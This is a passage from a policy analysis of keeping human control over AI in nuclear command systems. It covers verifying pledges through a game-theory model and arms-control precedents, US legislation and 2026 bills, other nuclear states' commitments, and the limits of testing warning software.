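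A threat of automated retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that broke the norm to make such a threat would announce it. Other governments would then have to work out whether the system was real. Schwartz and Horowitz expect some states to bluff, because a bluff could deter enemies without the danger of a real system. A state has more reason to cheat secretly when the advantage does not depend on the enemy knowing, as with faster warning or better advice on targets. Leaders might also keep automated retaliation secret if they wanted it mainly to reassure themselves.

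### How much detection a promise needs

A repeated game, a model in which the same players face the same choice period after period, shows how good detection has to be. Suppose two states have promised restraint. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative size matters:

- *c* = 3 is what each state gets per period while both keep the promise.
- *t* = 5 is what a state gets in a period in which it cheats while the other keeps the promise.
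- *p* = 1 is what each gets per period once cheating has come to light and restraint has collapsed for good.
- *d* is the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. At *d* = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now.
- *q* is the chance per period that the other state detects cheating.

A state that cheats for one period gains *t* − *c*, which is 2. If the other state detects it, the cheat loses *c* − *p*, also 2, in every later period. The first of those losses counts for 2*d*, the next for 2*d*², and so on. The whole series adds up to:

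*d*(*c* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The state suffers this loss only with probability *q*, so cheating does not pay if:

*q* × *d*(*c* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ *t* − *c*

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of detection at which restraint holds:

*q* ≥ (*t* − *c*)(1 − *d*) ÷ [*d*(*c* − *p*)]

At *d* = 0.9 the future loss is worth 18, so cheating for a gain of 2 is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 2 in 18, or about 11%. At *d* = 0.5 the future loss is worth only 2, so only certain detection would deter cheating. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat until somebody notices, because it faces the same gamble in every period.

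An 11% chance of detection per period is low. If a period is a year, a state that cheated would have a 31% chance of going undetected for ten years, yet the promise would still hold because there is so much to lose. Intelligence services that occasionally recruit an official or intercept a message might achieve that rate of detection.

The value of *d* depends on both a government's patience and the chance that the political relationship will continue, because a state loses nothing by cheating on an agreement that was about to collapse anyway. If a government discounts the future by 5% a year and sees a 95% chance that the relationship will last another year, *d* is about 0.9. If it sees a 50% chance, *d* falls to 0.475, and even certain detection would not be enough to deter cheating. New START had inspectors, but Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine.

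The temptation to cheat matters just as much. The next table varies *t* and *d* and keeps the other payoffs the same.

| Payoff from cheating (*t*) | Chance of detection needed at *d* = 0.9 | At *d* = 0.7 | At *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 7 | 22% | 86% | Impossible |

If AI Frontiers is right about political leaders, a promise about the launch decision belongs in the top row, where even poor intelligence is enough. A limit on warning software probably belongs lower, because the software has more military value. A serious crisis could immediately move either promise down and to the right, because fear of a first strike makes automation more attractive and neither side expects the relationship to last long.

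The model leaves out false accusations, which are likely when nobody can inspect anything. Let *f* be the chance per period that a state that has kept its promise faces a false accusation that ends the agreement. The condition becomes:

*q* ≥ *f* + (*t* − *c*)(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)) ÷ [*d*(*c* − *p*)]

With the original payoffs, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 5%, the required chance of detection rises from 11% to about 21%. It rises because keeping the promise no longer fully protects a state, and because an agreement that may end by mistake is worth less. Making monitoring more sensitive can therefore do harm if it produces mostly false alarms.

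Accidents do not fit the model. A fault or a wrong setting could remove a human from a decision without anyone choosing to cheat, and the threat of punishment does not prevent faults. The lowest payoff in the game represents renewed competition, but a mistaken launch could be so destructive that there is no next period. The model also assumes that a state that catches another cheating will abandon its own restraint, but in one important case the state did not.

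### Two promises without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no system of inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1974, a year before the convention came into force, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that concealed much of a biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

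Other governments had clues. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

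Poor detection is only part of the explanation. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, largely because it saw little military use for them alongside its nuclear arsenal. It did not resume making them when it began to suspect Soviet cheating. Moscow therefore risked embarrassment but not a renewed American programme. In the model's terms, *c* and *p* were almost equal for the Soviet Union. When they are equal, no chance of detection is high enough to deter a state that sees any gain in cheating.

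A right to inspect might not have helped much. Fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, just as the same computer can run permitted or forbidden software. Governments may also hesitate to use the rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none has taken place.

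The second promise had even less legal backing, with no treaty, ratification or inspection, but it worked much better. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles). It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

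By mid-1992, the United States had brought the weapons home from its ships and foreign bases. Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters. Nobody outside Russia can confirm the figure, and American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia has not kept all its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. Even so, thousands of warheads left service within a few years, far sooner than a treaty would have removed them.

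Both presidents wanted to get rid of most of these weapons. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet warheads, and Gorbachev had reason to bring them back from republics that were breaking away. American short-range missiles in Germany had lost their purpose, because most of the targets they could reach were in countries that were no longer enemies. For most of the weapons, neither side had anything to gain by cheating, so the promises could hold without a way to detect it. Bush also acted without waiting for a Soviet reply, so neither side had to bargain over terms, and relations were improving. The promises look weakest where Russia's armed forces still saw a use for the weapons.

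A promise that a human will make the launch decision resembles the 1991 cuts, at least in peacetime, because leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. A limit on AI in warning or advice looks more like the biological weapons ban, because the technology also has civilian uses, the work is secret, and armed forces may believe that rivals are cheating and that they need the same advantage. But even the promise on launch could be reversed much faster than the 1991 cuts. A command could change the setting on a console in minutes, whereas a government needs months or years to replace an artillery shell it has dismantled.

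### What partial checks could add

Full verification looks out of reach, so most proposals are for confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish these from traditional arms control because they reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), an Institute for Security and Technology study sponsored by the US State Department, considered such measures along with unilateral principles and codes of conduct.

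Exchanging doctrines would be the easiest measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which draws on three years of talks among experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, proposes that those states publish their nuclear doctrines, including the role of AI in NC3, and expand their shared glossary of nuclear terms. It concedes that openness about algorithms may be "utopian". Published doctrines would help governments agree on what counts as breaking the norm, which should reduce false accusations, but they could not expose a state that broke it.

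The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. That leaves open whether he would say the same once the technology improved. Russia went further in a report to the NPT conference in May 2026, quoted by Kimball, saying that human judgement plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons and calling this approach an "immutable constant". This is the clearest Russian promise so far, but a "decisive role" could mean one officer with a button or a person at every step. Russian diplomats could clarify which it means without revealing anything about Russia's equipment.

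Shared testing standards could do more for safety. The Future of Life Institute wants common methods for testing AI in NC3, along with regular technical meetings. States could agree, for example, that before using any warning program they will test it on simulations of the known false alarms, including those caused by sunlight on clouds and by a training tape loaded by mistake. Each could run the tests in private. A rival would not learn whether the program had passed, or whether the command later installed a different version. But every state wants its own warning system to work, and each gains if its rival's works too. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, as a precedent.

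Some proposals depend on trust that does not yet exist. Saltini recommends a moratorium on high-risk AI models in NC3, with a scoring system to identify them. The scores would help a government restrain itself, but its rivals could not see which models it had scored. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for regular reports by military officials and for independent audits. A foreign auditor would learn more than the audited government wants to reveal, while an auditor with that government's security clearance would do little to reassure its rivals.

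Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. Su and colleagues suggest borrowing from a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. A captain can see that another ship has come too close without inspecting it. Similar rules could keep uncrewed underwater vehicles away from submarines that carry nuclear missiles, though a state might have to reveal where its submarine had been to prove a violation. Su and colleagues also propose a ban on autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. They say it might have to cover vehicles able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise relabel a nuclear vehicle as conventional.

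Notification covers accidents, which the game leaves out. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. Faults in AI warning programs could easily be added to that list, and the new incident channel between the United States and China could carry reports of them. Su and colleagues think a dedicated line might be particularly useful for India and Pakistan.

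India and Pakistan have also shown how notification fails. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two armed forces already had a hotline, but India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it. The officers responsible for a mistake may be reluctant to report it, and they may not understand a software fault quickly enough to explain it. It would be more realistic to require a report within minutes that something has gone wrong, and an explanation later.

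Demonstrations could show a rival how people actually work with the machines. The best precedent also concerned a software fault. At the end of 1999 the United States and Russia feared that the "millennium bug", a flaw in how computers stored dates, might produce false warnings of attack. For several weeks, Russian officers sat beside American officers at an air force base in Colorado, watching data from the American warning system. The Russians saw only what the Americans chose to share, and they could not have detected a hidden program. But officers from either country could have asked the other about a strange signal and received an answer at once. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre of this kind in Moscow. Disputes over taxes and liability delayed it, relations worsened, and it never opened.

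## Turning a pledge into law, doctrine and procedure

Most of the steps that would turn a promise of human control into daily practice are domestic, so a government can take them without another country's agreement. Clinton and Putin needed each other's help to open a warning centre in Moscow, but either could have changed the rules in his own command posts without asking anyone. However, a later government can undo these domestic steps just as freely.

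New technology could also undo these norms. A rule that names a function, such as deciding to launch, should last longer than one that names a type of machine, because engineers may build another type that does the same job. Whether a rule survives a change of government depends mostly on how many people would have to agree to drop it and whether outsiders would notice.

### Four anchors

A government can anchor a promise in statute, published doctrine, the rules for buying and testing equipment, or the habits of its armed forces.

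Some statutes are harder to undo than others. The US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and many of its provisions lapse unless Congress renews them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* gives an example from another part of nuclear policy. Every year from fiscal 2017, Congress forbade the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. In the act for fiscal 2026, it moved this rule into Title 10, the permanent body of law on the armed forces. Opponents could previously end the rule by blocking one renewal, but now they have to win a vote to repeal it.

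Doctrine is easier to change, because a president or minister can replace one document with another. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework on AI in national security that prohibited removing the human from steps critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Any later president could withdraw it with a signature. Senator Adam Schiff tried to address this weakness in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate. It would tie autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025. The Pentagon could still revise those principles, but it would have to give 30 days' public notice before any revision took effect.

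Procurement and testing rules determine what systems military commands receive. If a contract requires a key that an officer must turn, removing the key later takes money and engineering work, whereas a software update can remove a confirmation box on a screen. Officials can also waive testing rules, often without telling the public.

Habits take the longest to build. American crews have worked for decades under a two-person rule, which keeps anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. No official could erase that training with a memorandum, but habits can also undermine a formal safeguard. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that after the Pentagon fitted locks to its Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, Strategic Air Command set the codes to all zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, commanders who cared more about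 ensuring that missiles would always launch when ordered than that they would never launch without authorization disabled the locks without breaking any published rule.

| Anchor | Who can reverse it in the United States | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent statute | Congress, normally with the president | Yes |
| Yearly provision | Congress, by not renewing it | Only if they compare the acts |
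| Published doctrine | The president or defence secretary | Usually, when the new text appears |
| Procurement and testing rules | Senior officials, by waiver or in the next contract | Seldom |
| Military habits | Nobody quickly, though they can erode | Hardly ever |

### The American record up to 2025

The promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was only doctrine, but it has survived a change of president. Kimball quotes the American report to the 2026 NPT conference, in which the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 review limited the promise to "critical" actions, so the newer wording is broader on paper, though having a single officer somewhere in the chain might satisfy it.

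Other American commitments have faded. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research centre, Trump's AI Action Plan does not mention nuclear command. The administration has also neglected, though not rescinded, the Political Declaration on military AI.

Congress has moved slowly towards a binding rule. In 2023 the Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. A spending ban is a strong tool because officials who defy it break the law. The bill did not pass.

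In December 2024 Congress adopted a much softer provision, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It opens with Congress's opinion that AI offers opportunities in early warning, planning and the modelling of weapons but calls for particular care. It then states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". The section contains no ban, funding restriction or reporting requirement.

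Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. The provision's "should not" is much weaker than that. But the phrase "positive human actions" is useful because it means a person has to do something before an order goes ahead. A console that transmitted a launch order after ten seconds of silence would therefore violate the policy. The phrase applies only to executing the president's decision, though, so a similar timer on a missile warning would not clearly violate anything in the section.

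The act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions mentions no rule on AI in nuclear command. So Congress apparently left its policy on AI in nuclear command unchanged in the same year that it made the minimum number of missiles permanent.

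### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted this language from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee then approved the whole draft by 18 votes to 9, as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

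The bill's sponsors, Coons and Reed (2026), open *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* with the danger of falling behind China and Russia rather than a call to slow military AI, then add that "speed must be matched with care". The committee likewise urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. This probably helps explain the support from both parties, as the armed forces lose nothing from a ban on something they do not want.

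U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would have required them to give up more. It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. The two texts cover different steps.

| Step | Committee draft | Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | No ban | No ban, but possibly special approval |
| Choosing nuclear targets | No ban | Ban |
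| Deciding to launch | Ban | AI may not replace accountable human judgement |
| Carrying out the launch | Unclear | Ban |

The committee's draft refers to a "decision to initiate" a launch, which leaves it unclear whether the draft covers execution. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) paraphrases it more broadly, as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Gillibrand's text may be too broad. It borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That definition should still apply after many changes in technology, but read broadly, it might also cover some older software that already helps transmit orders. A ban on AI in execution would then disrupt the present system.

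Gillibrand's bill would also require a senior official, at least an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to approve each "high-consequence" use of AI in writing. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to test the system under realistic and hostile conditions, record its known failure modes, and provide a way to override it and a fallback if it failed. Congress would get 15 days' notice before the first deployment in each category of use, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill mentions NC3 in its definition of high-consequence uses, but leaves missile warning out of the list of uses that the secretary must designate as high-consequence. A secretary who considered a missile-warning filter to be routine might therefore avoid the procedure.

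The committee's draft has its own testing rules and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, would check the systems. The testing rules would achieve little without staff to run the tests, and the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

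The House passed its version of the defence act in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers published separate versions that day. Until Congress passes a single text and the president signs it, section 1638 remains Congress's main statement on the subject.

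A ban on machine launch decisions would be worth putting in Title 10, since the armed forces accept it now but might not always. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) argued for a statute, citing the mistrust between the United States and China. The ban takes no decision away from the president, so any claim that it intrudes on the president's constitutional powers would be weak. Presidents sometimes make that claim about laws on how they command the armed forces. Enforcement would depend largely on congressional committees with access to secret programmes, because courts would seldom hear such a case.

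### Software that enters through the wider network

A law about nuclear command may miss software that the Pentagon buys for other purposes. The United States is building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a set of networks meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Its planners list integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where "appropriate", as a main line of effort, according to Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. CJADC2 is supposed to give commanders AI software that analyzes battlefield data and presents possible responses.

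Suppose the Army buys such a tool to track enemy missile launchers in a conventional war. Strategic Command later connects to the same data feed because the feed is better than its own. No official has approved AI for nuclear use, and no contract mentions it, but the president's advisers now rely on the tool's picture of the war. Problems can arise even if the two systems do not share a program. Kimball warns that a rival's cyberattack on the conventional network could look like an attack on the nuclear forces if the two were integrated, and that misconfigured conventional software could cause accidental nuclear use.

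Strategic Command wants more of this integration. In 2024 its commander said AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, and linked this to the Pentagon's drive for an "AI-first" workforce. He was describing the analysis of large streams of data, not launch decisions. Still, officers trained in an AI-first organisation will develop different habits from those who learned to compare two separate displays.

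A workable rule would therefore require officials to assess any outside system before it supplied information to nuclear command, as though they had bought it for that purpose. Neither the committee's ban nor section 1638 requires this.

### Britain, France, China and Russia

The other four NPT nuclear-weapon states have published much less. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. Each new prime minister also writes letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. Britain therefore already relies on a human decision made in advance, but another human has to read it and act on it. Britain has no known statute on AI in nuclear command, so a new government could drop the promise as easily as an American president could drop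 a posture review.

In France, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. France's main public commitment on AI is the formula it shares with Britain and the United States, and no published French law or procedure appears to support it.

China's authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands its armed forces, according to AI Frontiers. Xi holds that post and agreed to human control in 2024, so the promise is fairly credible while he stays in office. It is much less informative about his successor, or about the software used to brief either of them.

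Russia has the clearest published rule on who decides to use nuclear weapons. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised by decree in November 2024, gives that decision to the president. Its report to the 2026 NPT conference adds "strict oversight" by the highest military and political leaders. Russia also has the strongest motive for an automated fallback. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire argue that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia has not explained how its doctrine applies to Perimeter, whose crew might act after the president is dead.

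None of the four appears to have published rules for testing or buying AI for nuclear command, or described how crews train with it, though they may have such rules in secret. The American record is better mainly because Congress debates and publishes its defence laws, but it also contains very little about crews.

### Assessing a system before connecting it

An article in War on the Rocks warns that it is "too early to take a victory lap" over promises of human control, because preventing a machine from taking control of the weapons does little to prevent unintended launches by people. It recommends assessing risks and putting safeguards and redundancy in place before integrating AI into nuclear decision-making.

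The Federation of American Scientists has the most specific plan for the United States. Its *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for one standard framework for assessing AI risks, written jointly by the Pentagon's policy and nuclear offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would lead its implementation. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that coordinates nuclear programmes, so that someone would raise AI risks when the council discusses new equipment. The plan needs no treaty and perhaps no new law. Its weakness is that Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use.

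Testing has a limit that no framework can remove. Suppose officials want to be 95% sure that a warning program raises false alarms on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, the rate in the earlier example of satellite alarms. If each day is independent, a program with exactly that rate gets through *n* days without a false alarm with probability:

(1 − 0.0001)^*n*

This probability falls to 5% only when *n* is about 30,000 days, or 82 years. American warning satellites have been in orbit since 1970, so a complete archive would cover roughly 20,000 days. A program with the unacceptable rate would still have a 14% chance of replaying all of them without an error. The test would be even weaker if engineers had trained the program on the same archive. Simulations can add any number of days, but they include only the faults that somebody thought of. The designers of the Soviet satellites had not anticipated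 the sunlight that caused the satellites' false alarm in 1983.

Approval also goes out of date, since each update can change how a program behaves. Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to monitor its autonomous weapons continuously and identify changes that call for new tests. The same requirement would make sense for warning software, though it would slow the updates that fix known faults.

### Limits on functions, sensors and time

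Because testing cannot prove that a warning program is safe, the system around it has to be designed to tolerate errors. Kimball wants automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a human approved it. He would also keep AI out of target selection, both for peacetime war plans and for new options during a war. Lin is more permissive in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He puts meaningful human control first among his principles but sees benefits from AI in maintenance and operational planning.

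Keeping sensor channels separate is probably the best value among the proposed limits. As the false-alarm calculation showed, a second alarm adds almost nothing if it repeats the first one's mistakes. A procurement office could require different contractors to write the infrared and radar software and to train it on different data. Officers could still use a fused display, provided that they also saw the separate result from each source. This would cost more than buying one program, but it would fit the American practice of confirming an alert with sensors that work on two different physical principles. Merged software could weaken that practice even if nobody decided to abandon it.

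Protecting decision time is harder. If software cut the assessment of an alert from three minutes to thirty seconds, the president would gain at most two and a half minutes, and only if they weren't used for something else. A command could reserve that time by rule, for instance by requiring that leaders see the evidence before any recommended option. But the deadline comes from the plan to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Kimball proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which could give a leader hours to decide. The risk is that a country could lose its land-based missiles in a real attack. A country with submarines at sea can accept that risk more easily than one that keeps most of its weapons in known places.

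Saltini, of the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, makes the most restrictive proposal, a moratorium on high-risk models. A pause would prevent dependence on AI from building up while researchers learn more. But it needs a condition for ending, or the first leader who finds it inconvenient will decide when it ends. Tying the moratorium to a risk assessment would partly solve this problem. A model would not be used for warning or advice until it passed, and each new version would have to be assessed again.

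### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Main measures | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | One risk framework, AI experts on the Nuclear Weapons Council | The United States alone |
| European Leadership Network | Scoring of models, pause for those with high risk | Each state, preferably together |
| SIPRI | Risk assessment, shared definitions, rules for behaviour | Each state for assessment, several for the rest |
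| Future of Life Institute | Published doctrines, common testing methods | The five NPT nuclear-weapon states |

Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, think the lack of agreed terms is holding back standards. Governments use "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what they mean. Usually, a person in the loop must approve an action, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. A government that treated the two as equivalent could replace approval with a veto and say that nothing had changed. The Federation's plan avoids this problem because it applies to one country, whose officials can choose their own definitions.

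*Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's journal, published two features on these questions on 1 November 2026. *AI and Nuclear Command* argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Federation's plan, by contrast, leaves other governments out. *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations* covers the dangers of AI across the nuclear enterprise, beyond the launch decision. Kimball wants both national laws and international agreements because he considers changeable national policies inadequate. He is right that such policies are easy to change, but the powers have not yet agreed on a single operational safeguard for AI.

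### Secrecy and useful AI

Military officials have good reason to worry that detailed rules would reveal too much. If a law set the threshold at which a warning filter raises an alert, an enemy could design an attack to stay below it. An enemy would also know which backup channels to jam if the law named them.

The usual reply is to publish the principle and keep the settings secret. American law already contains exact figures on nuclear forces, such as the 400 deployed missiles and 450 launch facilities that the Air Force must keep. Other countries can count silos by satellite, so those figures reveal less than a software threshold would. But a rule that two warning channels may not share code reveals almost nothing that an attacker could use. Congress could receive the settings in a classified annex, as it does with details of many weapons programmes. The public would then have to trust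 the committees, and foreign governments would learn only the principle.

The other objection is that strict limits would keep out AI that makes nuclear war less likely or less destructive. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president with only a few minutes to decide is already severely constrained. An AI tool might let the president compare tailored options and estimate the civilian deaths each would cause. The result might still be worse than what a large staff could produce with days to think, but a president in this kind of crisis would have neither.

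This is a serious objection to Kimball's ban on AI in targeting. A leader who could see that one option would kill a hundred thousand people and another ten million would be better informed than one who had only a list of plan names. But the leader could not check either figure in six minutes, and models have given inconsistent answers when asked the same nuclear questions repeatedly. The main problem is lack of time, so it would make more sense to restrict AI by how long people have to check its output than by its function. Planners could use AI to estimate damage in peacetime, when analysts have months to test the results, and put the checked estimates in the president's satchel. The rule would exclude new options that software generated during an attack. That would lose some flexibility, though less than a complete ban.

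The objection is weak against the other measures. Section 1638 expressly supports using AI in early warning, and separate channels, testing and fallback procedures would still allow it. The ban on machine launch decisions would prohibit only a use that no government says it wants.

### What a government can do alone

States can adopt most of these measures without international consensus. Testing, separate channels, records of near misses and training in how to reject an alert make a mistaken launch less likely in the state that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. The nuclear-armed states have no reason to delay them until there is a UN text or an agreed definition of human control.

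Other measures are harder for a state to sustain alone. If the United States paused high-risk models while China kept installing them, every report of Chinese progress would give the Pentagon an argument for ending the pause. Coons and Reed already argue that the United States could lose a decisive advantage if it fails to match Chinese and Russian investment. Decision time also depends partly on other countries, since a rival that moves its missiles closer or plans to fire sooner leaves the countries it threatens with fewer minutes to decide.

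National rules also reassure some rivals more than others. Chinese officials can read an American statute and watch Congress question the Pentagon about it. American officials would learn less from a Chinese statute, because China's legislature does not oppose the party leadership in public. Washington would therefore not gain equivalent confidence by waiting for China to pass an equivalent law before passing its own.

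Without consensus, each country can make only its own systems safer. The United States could require separate infrared and radar software in its next warning contracts, which would make a mistaken American launch less likely. This would not reduce the risk that a false alarm in Russia leads to a strike on the United States. To reduce that risk, Washington would need Moscow to adopt a similar rule, or at least to explain how its officers check an alert before it reaches the president.
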